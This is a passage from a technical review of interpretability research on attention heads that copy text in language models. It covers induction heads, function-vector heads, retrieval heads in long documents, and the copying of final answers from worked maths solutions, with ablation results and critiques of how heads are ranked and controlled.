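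The grouping uses only the weights, but Wang chose which group to ablate by first finding the induction heads from their attention on repeated tokens, then picking the group that contained them. Wang compared this group with random heads and did not test the other four groups. This may be a weaker test than comparing it with another tightly connected group.

### What the other 25 heads do

Wang mean-ablated the heads, averaging over similar repeated-token prompts. The controls for each set of heads were five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the original.

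| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Number | Gain destroyed | Median of controls | Highest control | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% | 0.21 |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 0.31 |
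| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 0.51 |

Removing the whole group raises the loss on the repeat to 11.76, close to the 12.41 on the random block. The loss on the random block barely changed, so the gain on the repeat mostly disappeared because the model had stopped copying.

Wang describes the 25 heads outside the top five as nearly inert individually, so a ranking by single-head ablation would put them near the bottom. Yet removing all 25 destroys 72.9% of the gain, more than removing the induction heads does. Removing head 4.11 alone destroys 1.9%, and removing the other 24 together does no more damage than removing some random sets of heads. These two effects add up to only 15.4%. The name movers and their backups showed the same pattern.

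Wang concludes that the 25 heads carry redundant machinery for induction, but a head can be necessary for copying without copying anything itself. Removing the 25 heads eliminated most of the model's copying even though the five induction heads were still intact, probably because many of the 25 supply information that determines where the induction heads attend. The separate effects of 60.8% and 72.9% fit this explanation, since they add up to well over the 94.7% for the whole group. If one set of heads finds the position and another copies from it, removing either set stops the copying, so removing both has little further effect.

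Some of the 25 probably copy. The study of the name task found that most of the name movers also write towards the right token on repeated random sequences, and two of the three are in this group. Direct logit attribution could separate the heads that copy from the others that copying depends on. Until someone does this, the group is best described as 30 heads that copying depends on, an unknown number of which copy.

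The MLP layers also contribute, but their contribution is spread across many neurons. Wang ranked neurons by how strongly their output lines up with what the five induction heads read. Ablating the top 100 removed 0.6% of the gain, and ablating the top 1,000 (2.7% of all neurons) removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons.

### Larger models and weaker controls

Wang repeated the experiment on five more models. The last two columns are medians of random controls. The GPT-2 small controls differ slightly from those above because they come from different random draws.

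| Model | Heads in the model | Heads in the group | Gain destroyed: top five heads | Gain destroyed: whole group | Control with the same number per layer | Control from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 30 (21%) | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 47 (12%) | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 184 (26%) | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
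| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 32 (22%) | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 25 (17%) | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 443 (43%) | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 medium gives the clearest result after GPT-2 small. A group of 12% of the heads accounts for 93.4% of the gain, while random sets account for 2%. But the top five heads, which dominated in the small model, hardly matter. Five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because removing five of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B destroys 41.3% of the gain. GPT-2 medium and large may have more heads that can take over when the top five are removed.

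In GPT-2 large, the ablation destroys more than 100% of the gain, meaning that the model predicts the repeat worse than the random block. Its loss also rises from 12.56 to 14.73 on the random block and by 4.8 on ordinary text. Removing a quarter of the heads has broken the model in general, so the result is weak evidence about copying in particular. Removing random sets of the same size also destroys more than 20% of the gain.

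The group in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 heads, or 43% of the model's heads, so it is not a small set. In 17 layers it includes more than half the heads, which leaves too few outside the group for a fair control with the same number of heads per layer. Wang had to fill that control with 222 heads from the group itself, and removing it eliminated 90.5% of the gain. Removing a second control of 443 heads from outside the group, about three quarters of the remaining heads, reduced the gain by only 2.9%. So the group contains something that copying needs, but the outside heads may also sit in layers that matter less for induction. Neither control shows whether all 443 heads in the group are needed.

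GPT-Neo fails both controls because ablating random heads does nearly as much damage as ablating the group. Wang treats this result as a caveat rather than evidence.

How heads are ranked can also change how concentrated copying looks. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tried three times to remove induction from Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. The intact model's top prediction was the right copy only 3.7% of the time in this test, so even large percentage cuts were small in absolute terms. Ablating six heads chosen by an automatic method cut this rate by 43%, and ablating three better-chosen heads cut it by 77%, to 0.85%. A screen of all heads for induction then found eight whose ablation cut it to 0.10% and 11 whose ablation cut it to zero. Ablating just one head, which the automatic method had classified mainly as attending to the first token, halved induction.

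Even when many heads take part in copying, they may depend on a few shared directions in the residual stream. Wang picked two directions that the heads share widely and that carry information about position more than about particular tokens. Deleting these two of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small removed 92.3% of the gain, compared with 0.2% for two random directions. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6, about three times as much as ablating the 30 heads did. In the Pythia models, the loss rose by between 8 and 10, which indicates severe damage to the models in general.

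### Induction heads and learning from examples

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads, besides repeating text, might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In small models, removing induction heads reduced this difference. They did not run ablations on larger models and described the evidence there as correlational.

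In-context learning more often means learning a task from a few examples, such as pairs of words and their opposites. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared two kinds of heads that might produce this ability, induction heads and function-vector heads. A function vector is a compact representation of a task that a researcher can extract from certain heads and add to the model's activations on a new prompt. For example, one such vector makes a model produce antonyms when the prompt contains no antonym pairs (*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, 2026).

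To score a head, Yin and Steinhardt shuffle the answers in a prompt with ten examples, so that the examples no longer show the task. They then replace the head's output with its average over prompts with correct examples. The score is

$$S_{FV} = p(\text{right answer after the replacement}) - p(\text{right answer before it})$$

They scored all heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, then mean-ablated the top 1% to 20% of heads in each ranking. They used 26 tasks to compute the function-vector scores and 19 others to measure the damage from ablation.

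Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy on the tasks more than removing induction heads did, and the gap widened with model size. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random heads. The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The two scores are still related, since the typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads, and the typical induction head scored higher on the function-vector measure than 90–95% of all heads.

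Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations, keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. They conclude that the earlier damage came mostly from removing heads with both properties. This may also explain the result in OPT-66B, where the important heads overlapped with those that scored well on copying and prefix matching.

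The order was reversed on Olsson's measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads worsened this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap was smaller in larger models. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies arises because they measure different things.

These results aren't evidence against the idea that induction heads copy tokens. In a task like giving antonyms, copying usually can't produce the right answer because it isn't in the prompt. The exclusion rule also tests only what induction heads add while the best function-vector heads are in place, and other heads may compensate for the ones removed.

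Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three models of about 3 billion parameters. Function-vector heads mattered more for learning from examples, and induction heads mattered more for the drop in loss over a text. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing further into the text, while the damage from removing function-vector heads levelled off. This makes sense if induction heads copy, since a longer text gives them more to copy from.

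The two types of head are also related in training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined, and no head changed from function-vector to induction. They suggest that heads learn induction as a step toward the more complex function-vector mechanism. Another explanation is that these heads still perform induction, but their attention looks less like it as they take on the function-vector role too. They consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts accuracy.

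*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* selected function-vector heads in three Pythia models by how sensitive they are to the answers in the examples, and found that some of them work against the right answer. Ablating the top k heads in such a ranking would remove helpful and opposing heads together, as it would with name movers and negative name movers.

How a model was trained can also affect how many induction heads it has. One of Kapl's models grew from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers, after which the copies trained separately. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. When the group ablated larger fractions of the induction heads, this model lost more of its ability to use the prompt than a model of the same size trained at full depth from the start.

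## Retrieval heads in long documents

An induction head needs an earlier occurrence of the current token. When someone asks a model about a long report, the answer may appear only once, in words that the question doesn't share, so the model has to find the right passage before it can copy anything. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that do this and called them retrieval heads. They reported, first in a 2024 preprint, that these make up fewer than 5% of a model's heads.

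### The needle-in-a-haystack test

Wu's group built their search on a test that Greg Kamradt published in 2023. A researcher hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text about something else (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. In a common version, the needle is a recommendation to eat a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day.

Wu's group prepared three sets of questions, needles and haystacks. They varied the haystack's length from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens in 20 steps and placed the needle at ten depths for each length. This made about 600 tests per model. They checked by hand that the models could not answer the questions from memory.

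### Scoring one answer token by token

The retrieval score measures how often a head's strongest attention falls on the very token that the model is copying. For each token the model generates, a head earns credit if its largest attention weight is on a position inside the needle and that position holds the token the model outputs. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens for which head $h$ earns credit and $k$ is the needle, then

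$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

Take the ten quoted words as the needle, with each word as one token. The two heads below are invented.

| Token the model outputs | Head A attends most to | Head B attends most to |
|---|---|---|
| eat | start of the input | start of the input |
| a | **a** | start of the input |
| sandwich | **sandwich** | start of the input |
| in | **in** | start of the input |
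| Dolores | **Dolores** | **Dolores** |
| Park | **Park** | **Park** |
| on | **on** | Park |
| a | **a** | start of the input |
| sunny | sandwich | start of the input |
| day | **day** | start of the input |

Bold entries count toward the score, so head A scores 0.8 and head B scores 0.2. Head A behaves like an induction head. It misses "eat" because no matching word precedes it in the answer. It misses "sunny" because the current word, "a", occurs twice in the needle and the head attends to the word after the first occurrence. The score therefore can't separate retrieval heads from induction heads, which Wu's group describe as closely connected.

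The score also doesn't depend on how large the largest attention weight is or what the head writes. A head that puts half its attention on the start of the input and 40% on the right word scores zero, while a head that puts 20% on the right word gets the full score if the rest is spread thinly.

Averaging over tests also hides how consistently a head copies. A head that copies every token in one test out of ten scores 0.1, and so does a head that copies one token in ten in every test. Wu's group separated these cases by counting the tests in which each head scored above zero. In a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to inputs of 80,000 tokens, 12 heads scored above zero in every test, and in a long-input version of Yi 6B, 36 did.

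### Wu's results

Wu and colleagues studied 11 models from 2023 and early 2024. The models came from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5), and the smallest had 6 billion parameters. The group called a head a retrieval head if its average score exceeded 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads qualified, though the abstract gives the figure as less than 5%.

Retrieval heads seem to exist before a model learns to handle long inputs. The scores of individual heads in the original Llama 2 7B correlated at 0.84 with those in a version trained further to handle 80,000 tokens. The correlation was 0.87 between Qwen1.5 14B and its chat version. Correlations between model families were close to zero, but this is weak evidence that the families differ, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

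To test whether the heads matter, Wu's group removed them, starting with the highest-scoring. Without the top 20, the long-input Llama 2 7B scored 63.6 on the needle test, compared with 94.7 without 20 random heads. Removing more than 50, about 5% of the model's heads, lowered the score below 50. At first the model gave part of the answer, such as going to Dolores Park without the sandwich. As the group removed more heads, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead, and the remaining retrieval heads attended mostly to the start of the input.

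Results on other tasks were more mixed. On questions about recent news articles, removing 100 retrieval heads from Mistral 7B lowered the score by 23 points, while removing random heads had no significant effect. On school maths problems that the model solved step by step, the intact model got 45.1% right, and removing 100 retrieval heads cut this to 2.0%. But removing 100 random heads cut it to 21.3%, so more than half of the drop was not specific to retrieval heads. When the model had to answer the maths problems without writing out the steps, removing retrieval heads made no difference, but the intact model got only 2.5% right, so its score had little room to fall.

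### The threshold behind the 5%

The share of heads that count as specialised depends heavily on the cutoff score. Between 27% and 55% of heads scored above zero, 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, and 0.1% to 0.8% scored above 0.5. Wu's group chose 0.1 as the cutoff, but nothing in the model's behaviour changes at that value.

Later researchers have changed the threshold. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used pilot experiments to set it at 0.1 for Llama 3.1 and 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo 3. With these thresholds, they identified 40 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B (3.9%) and 79 of the 1,152 in Qwen3 8B (6.9%). They found the scores concentrated in a few heads in Llama 3.1 and spread more widely in Qwen3 and Olmo 3.

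Ma and Okazaki then trained each model to prefer its normal answers to the answers it gave with its retrieval heads removed. On a set of long-document tasks at 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1's score rose from 46.4 to 48.7, compared with 47.0 when the rejected answers came from the model with random heads removed. Qwen3 gained only 0.9 points, slightly less than with random heads removed. Ma and Okazaki suggest that Qwen3's other heads make up for the missing ones. This explanation fits the flatter distribution, but the training result is only indirect evidence for it.

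The "under 5%" figure counts the heads that often attend to the token being copied. Measuring how much of the copying depends on them requires ablation, which gives coarser evidence. In Wu's experiment, removing about 5% of the heads roughly halved the long-input Llama 2's needle score, so the other 95% still supported a good part of the behaviour. Some of that may be self-repair, and some may come from heads just below the threshold for counting as retrieval heads.

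### Does a fixed list suffice?

Wu's procedure yields one list of heads per model. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a list matches the heads that retrieve any single token. They applied Wu's two conditions at every step of the answer and counted the heads that met them. Their needle was a random identifier, which no model could have seen in training.

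| Model | Heads active per token, average | Heads active at least once | Similarity to the fixed top 20 | Similarity to the fixed top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 (23%) | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 (22%) | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 (36%) | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 (11%) | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4 mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 (23%) | 0.18 | 0.06 |

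The similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Lin's group point out that it falls as the fixed list grows, and conclude that most of the active heads are not on the list, even when it is long.

A fixed list of 20 heads does miss many active ones, but the arithmetic suggests that a list of 100 (between 6% and 15% of the heads in these models) contains nearly all of them. With the longer list, the two sets together contain at least 100 heads, so the number they share is at least 100 times the index. For Llama 3.1 the unrounded index is 0.1236, so on average at least 12.4 of the 13.0 active heads were on the list. The same calculation gives at least 89% for Qwen3 and about 99% for the other three models. The index falls only because most of the 100 heads are idle at any given token.

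Lin's group also ablated heads separately for each token. They generated the token once, noted which heads received credit, then removed those heads and generated it again. In Llama 3.1 8B this nearly eliminated correct answers, while removing the same average number of heads from the fixed list, or at random, had a much smaller effect. When they removed only the top few active heads, other heads from the fixed list began to receive credit, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 once they had removed 20.

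This comparison favours the heads chosen for each token, because the researchers picked them after seeing which heads attended to the token they were about to test. It identifies the heads that took part in one instance of copying but doesn't test whether anyone could have predicted them. The scoring is also strict, since one wrong character in the identifier counts as complete failure.

In another experiment, Lin's group trained a small network to predict from the model's internal state which heads would be active, then used the top five predicted heads to select which parts of a document the model could read. On questions that combine several facts, Llama 3.1 8B gave exact answers 45.6% of the time with this method, compared with 39.8% with five fixed heads. In three other models the gain was under two percentage points, and in Llama 3.2 3B the fixed heads did better, 42.8% to 38.4%.

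### Heads chosen by where the question points

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement that a head attend to the token being copied. They scored each head by how much attention the words of the question give to the relevant passage:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\ \sum_{d \in D^*} A_h^{t \to d}$$

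Here $q$ is the question, $D^*$ is the relevant passage or passages, and $A_h^{t \to d}$ is the attention of head $h$ from token $t$ to token $d$. The method requires knowing which passage is relevant but not the answer. Zhang's group averaged the score over 70 questions about long chat histories.

They then removed the top 32 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, about 3% of the total, and the model failed the needle test almost completely. Removing the 32 heads with the highest original retrieval scores did much less damage, even though those scores come from the needle test itself and Zhang's heads were chosen using different data.

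Zhang's score is measured while the model reads the question, before it has output anything. A high-scoring head might therefore locate the passage and pass its position on, as the S-inhibition heads do for the name movers, without copying any text itself. Removing such a head would still stop the copying. Zhang's group say they don't fully understand why their heads work so well.

They separated the effect of the score from the effect of the realistic questions by using the heads to find relevant passages in chat histories. In Llama 3.1 8B, 16 heads chosen by Wu's score on needle tests found 81.5% of the relevant passages. Choosing heads by the question-based score on the same needle tests raised this to 83.4%, and using the chat questions instead of the needle tests raised it to 85.6%. Random heads found 59.8%.

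### Scoring what a head writes

Answers to questions about documents are often not literal copies. Suppose the needle says that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks who lives in Paris. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and push the output towards "Yuki". Wu's score would not count this, because the attended token isn't the output. On NoLiMa, a version of the needle test with questions like this, the highest retrieval score of any head was 0.03, compared with 0.97 on the ordinary test.

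Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, introduced a score that they call LOCOS. It is direct logit attribution divided up by source position. The contribution that a head draws from position $j$ is

$$\phi_j = u_y^{\top}\,\alpha_j\, W_O v_j$$

where $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of the right answer, $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, and $W_O v_j$ is what the head would write if it attended only to that position. Gema's group add up $\phi_j$ over the needle, then subtract the amount that an average stretch of the same length contributes from the rest of the document. They average the result over the answer tokens in tests that the model passes.

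In their illustration, with made-up numbers, a 12-token needle sits in a 3,000-token text. The needle positions contribute 4.7 to the logit for "Yuki", and the other 2,988 positions contribute 58.3. The average 12-token stretch outside the needle contributes 58.3 × 12/2,988 = 0.23, so the score is 4.7 − 0.23, or about 4.5. A head can score high by writing much more from the needle than from an average stretch of the same length, even if most of its total contribution comes from elsewhere.

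Gema and colleagues ranked heads on one set of NoLiMa questions and ablated them on 800 others. They replaced each head's query with an average one, so that the head's attention no longer depended on the text. They measured the overlap between the model's answer and the right one with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1. In Qwen3 8B, the intact model scored 0.401. After they removed 50 heads (4% of the total), the results were:

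| How they chose the 50 heads | ROUGE-L after removal |
|---|---|
| Wu's score, on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Wu's score, on ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle compared with elsewhere | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The third row uses the LOCOS formula with the attention weight in place of $\phi_j$, and it accounts for about half of the improvement over Wu's score. Much of the gain therefore comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the document, which doesn't require knowing what the head writes. The attention-only version matched LOCOS on two of the six models that Gema's group tested, and in Gemma 3 27B, removing the 20 heads it selected lowered the score further than removing the 20 that LOCOS selected (0.118 against 0.369).

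Removing heads that write towards the answer does not always hurt performance much. Gema's group removed the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which contribute to the answer mainly from outside the needle, and performance stayed near the baseline. Removing the top LOCOS heads left the models' recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic nearly intact, so the damage was not general.

### How far the lists agree

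The scores choose noticeably different heads. For comparison, the last column gives the number that two random lists of the same length would share.

| Lists compared | Model | Heads in common | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's score and Zhang's score, top 32 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 1 |
| Wu's score and Zhang's score, top 64 | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4 |
| LOCOS and activation patching, top 10 | Qwen3 8B | 2 | under 1 |
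| LOCOS and activation patching, top 10 | Gemma 3 12B | 3 | under 1 |
| Zhang's score on separate samples of 128 questions, top 64 | Llama 3.1 8B | 51 to 53 | 4 |

The last row suggests that sampling noise explains little of the disagreement. Zhang's score gives nearly the same list whichever questions it uses, so lists from different scores differ mostly because the scores measure different things.

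Activation patching in this comparison restores one head at a time in a run without the needle, so a head that copies only when other heads also work would score low. Gema's group therefore describe their top heads as a circuit that matters as a whole, and do not claim that each head is essential.

No single list of heads does the most damage in every test when removed. Across six models and two further long-document tasks, removing 50 heads chosen by LOCOS did the most damage in six of the 12 combinations. On a task that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, the heads with the highest Wu scores mattered more than the LOCOS heads in both Gemma 3 models and in Olmo 3.1. Two lists with little in common could each be enough to break the behaviour, as with the induction heads and the heads that direct them. Removing the lists separately and then together, as Gong's group did with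 the name movers and their backups, would help to show whether the heads carry out different stages of the same process or substitute for one another.

### Selecting on some inputs, testing on others

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, provide a good example of how to test a ranking. They hid short records, each giving a city and its score, in passages of about 10,000 tokens, and asked models how many records there were. To rank the heads, they looked at the last token before the model gives its count and computed

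$$B_h = M_h \times \frac{e^{H_h}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of records, $M_h$ is the head's total attention on them, and $e^{H_h}$ is the effective number of records it attends to. A head that spreads 60% of its attention evenly over four of eight records scores 0.6 × 4/8 = 0.3.

Shan's group ranked the heads on 180 prompts and tested the ranking on 100 new ones. As controls, they drew three random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. Matching the layers matters because retrieval heads cluster in certain layers, and heads in those layers might matter more than average for any task. In Qwen3 8B, removing the top 32 heads changed the model's count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% for the controls. In Gemma 4 E4B, removing six heads changed it by 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for the controls. The random sets could include some of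 the selected heads, which would, if anything, shrink these gaps. But the new prompts used the same template, so the test doesn't show that the ranking carries over to other tasks.

A model cannot copy a count from the passage, because the number never appears there. But models do copy when they reason step by step, because they list the cities before giving a total. To study this mode, Shan's group ranked heads by how much they attended to the next record to be listed, then removed 128 heads from Qwen3 and six from Gemma. Failures to give the next city rose by 60 percentage points in Qwen3 and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 7 points when the group removed layer-matched heads instead.

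The effect on the final total is harder to interpret. Failures rose by 100 points in both models, but they also rose by 37 and 57 points under the controls. Shan's group kept the heads switched off for the rest of the answer, so small errors at each step could build up no matter which heads were off.

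## Copying the last number of a worked solution

Models also copy from text they have just written. A chat model usually solves an arithmetic problem by writing out the steps and then stating the answer, which often already appears in the steps. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, studied this final step in three small chat models: Qwen2.5-1.5B (336 heads), Llama-3.2-1B (512 heads) and Gemma-2-2B (208 heads). The problems came from GSM8K, a standard set of school maths word problems.

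### Does the answer come from the last number?

When the models solved 500 problems without interference, the final answer matched the last number in the written solution 97.2% of the time for Qwen, 97.4% for Llama and 96.0% for Gemma. Wrong answers matched it 90–96% of the time. Liu takes this as a sign of copying because, in Liu's view, a model that computed its answers would make errors that match other numbers too. But a model that makes a mistake in its working will also write the wrong result last and then report it, so the match alone is weak evidence of copying.

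Liu therefore edited the solutions. In each test, Liu inserted a worked solution as though the model had written it, added the marker "####" that comes before the answer, and let the model continue. The table gives the share of right answers on problems that each model had solved unaided. The rows use slightly different subsets of these problems.

| What the inserted solution contains | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
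|---|---|---|---|
| Every number correct | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong intermediate numbers, right answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Right intermediate numbers, wrong answer | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Right intermediate numbers, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No solution at all | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Wrong intermediate numbers made almost no difference as long as the right answer was there. When the intermediate numbers were right and the answer was wrong, Qwen gave that wrong answer 92% of the time, Llama 91% and Gemma 57%. Qwen did much better when the solution stopped before the answer. In about three quarters of these cut-off solutions, one arithmetic operation on numbers in the last remaining sentence would have given the answer. So Qwen could sometimes finish the calculation, but didn't when there was a number to copy.

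The Gemma column is less reliable because Gemma often failed to continue properly from an inserted solution. Liu also gives Gemma's accuracy with every number correct as 99.7% in an appendix and does not explain the difference.

In another test, Liu left the right answer in place and added a sentence after it that gave a wrong one. For example, a solution that reaches 72 might continue "Therefore, the answer is 45." Qwen copied the wrong number 94.9% of the time when that number was one away from the right answer and 88.1% of the time when it was a random number of the same length. Llama's rates were 94.7% and 87.2%. Gemma's were 19.4% and 11.7%, measured on the 196 problems where it handled the inserted text properly. Gemma may copy the wrong number mainly when the right one is missing, which would explain why its rate was 57% in the earlier test.

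"Copying the last number" is a slight simplification, because the wording around the number matters:

| How the planted number appears at the end | Copied by Qwen | Copied by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "Therefore, the answer is …" or similar | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| "Actually it should be …" or similar | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| The number alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| "Note: …" | 20.6% | 33.9% |

Something must direct the heads that do this copying to a number that the text presents as the answer, because attending to the most recent number isn't enough. The S-inhibition heads direct the name movers in a similar way.

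### Ranking the heads and removing them

Liu ranked heads by their attention weight on the right answer in the solution, measured at the last token before the model's own answer. This measure adapts the retrieval score from work on long documents, but uses the attention weight itself instead of checking whether the answer token has the largest weight. Liu ranked the heads on 100 problems and ran the ablations on different ones, 100 for Qwen and Llama and 165 for Gemma.

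The controls were sets of five random heads. Llama had 20 sets matched to the layers of the selected heads, followed by a larger test with 1,000 sets. Qwen and Gemma had only one set each. All ablations in this table are zero ablations.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 100% | 99% | 69.7% |
| Top five heads removed | 100% | 79% | 64.8% |
| Five random heads removed | 100% | 99% | 70.9% |
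| Largest loss from removing one head | 0 points | 0 points | 19.4 points |
| Five heads as a share of all heads | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

### Llama's five heads

Liu calls Llama's profile localized. The top five heads are in layers 10 to 15, the last six of the model's 16 layers, and they put between 25% and 38% of their attention on the answer. Removing any one of them did not lower performance, but removing all five lowered it by 20 points. Removing random sets of heads did not lower performance on average, and fewer than one in 1,000 sets lowered it as much, so the loss is specific to the selected heads.

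The type of wrong answer also changed after the ablation. None of the 21 wrong answers was a number copied verbatim from the solution, and 14 were two or three times the right answer. Liu interprets this as a switch from copying to faulty recalculation, which would mean the ablation damaged copying but left some arithmetic intact.

But 79% of the answers survived. Copying in Llama is localized in the sense that a few identifiable heads matter more than others, though the evidence doesn't show that those heads do most of it. Other heads may have compensated, or the answer's margin may have been large enough to hold without the five heads' contribution. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases. Mean ablation reduced accuracy even less, by at most 6.5 points.

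### Qwen's collapse after 14 heads

Removing Qwen's top five heads had no effect, so Liu kept removing heads in order of rank, testing 200 problems each time:

| Heads removed | Share of all heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 93.5% |
| 14 | 4.2% | 85.5% |
| 15 | 4.5% | 67.5% |
| 16 | 4.8% | 63.5% |
| 17 | 5.1% | 56.5% |
| 18 | 5.4% | 46.0% |
| 19 | 5.7% | 31.0% |
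| 20 | 6.0% | 22.0% |

Accuracy falls slowly up to 14 heads, then drops 18 points with the 15th and keeps falling steeply. Liu describes this as a sharp phase transition and calls the profile distributed.

Liu compares models using K50, which is 17 for Qwen, but never defines it in words. The numbers are consistent with K50 being the smallest number of top-ranked heads whose removal causes at least half the accuracy loss caused by removing 20. Removing 20 heads lowers Qwen's accuracy by 77.5 points, half of which is 38.75. Removing 16 heads lowers it by 36 points and removing 17 lowers it by 43, so K50 is 17. If K50 meant the point where accuracy falls to half its starting value, it would be 18. The choice of 20 as the endpoint hardly matters here, since K50 would rise only to 18 even if the endpoint were a complete loss of accuracy.

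A K50 of 17 heads is only 5% of the model's heads, so "distributed" means that removing a handful of heads doesn't break the behaviour, not that most of Qwen's heads take part. The sudden drop may also reflect how the experiment measures performance. If the model favours the right answer by a wide margin on most problems, removing heads can shrink that margin for a while without changing any answers, and then many answers change at about the same time. A plot of the logit difference would show whether the margin also falls suddenly.

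The controls are a more serious problem. Liu reports random controls only for sets of five heads, and ablating the five selected heads didn't damage Qwen either. Without a control of 20 random heads, we can't tell how much of the collapse is specific to copying. Mean ablation gives some evidence that the collapse isn't only an effect of setting outputs to zero. Replacing the top 20 heads' outputs with their averages over a reference set caused a drop of 33.5 points, 43% of the drop under zero ablation, with a K50 of 11.

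Activation patching provides further evidence by restoring lost accuracy. Shuffling the steps of a solution lowers Qwen's accuracy, mostly because it moves the answer away from the end. When Liu shuffled the other steps but kept the answer last, accuracy recovered almost completely. For the patching experiment, Liu ran the model on the ordered and shuffled versions of each solution, then replaced the outputs of selected heads in the shuffled run with their outputs from the ordered run. Liu chose 20 heads using 34 problems and tested them on 150 others. Patching all 20 raised accuracy from 69.3% to 88.0%, recovering 61% of the loss from shuffling.

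Patching head 0.8 alone raised accuracy to 81.3%, although removing any single head had not lowered accuracy. This would be expected if the heads can substitute for one another. Patching also avoids the objection that zeroed outputs are unlike anything the model normally computes, since both sets of outputs come from real runs.

Only six of the 20 heads that restore performance are also among the 20 that attend most to the answer, though only about one would be expected by chance. The patched heads may include some that help the model find the answer after shuffling. Liu argues that patching 20 random heads would restore much less performance, because the effects of single heads are very unequal, but does not report trying this.

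### Gemma's dominant head, and why two ablations disagree

In Gemma, zeroing head 14.4 (L14H4 in Liu's notation), one of 208 heads, lowered accuracy by 19.4 points, or about 32 of the 165 problems. This head had the largest effect, but it isn't among the five that attend most to the answer. Those five are all in layers 16 to 18, and removing them together lowered accuracy by only 4.9 points.

However, replacing the output of head 14.4 with its average caused a drop of only 0.5 points. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in models trained to reason, explains such differences by splitting a head's output into its average and the part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the part that varies.

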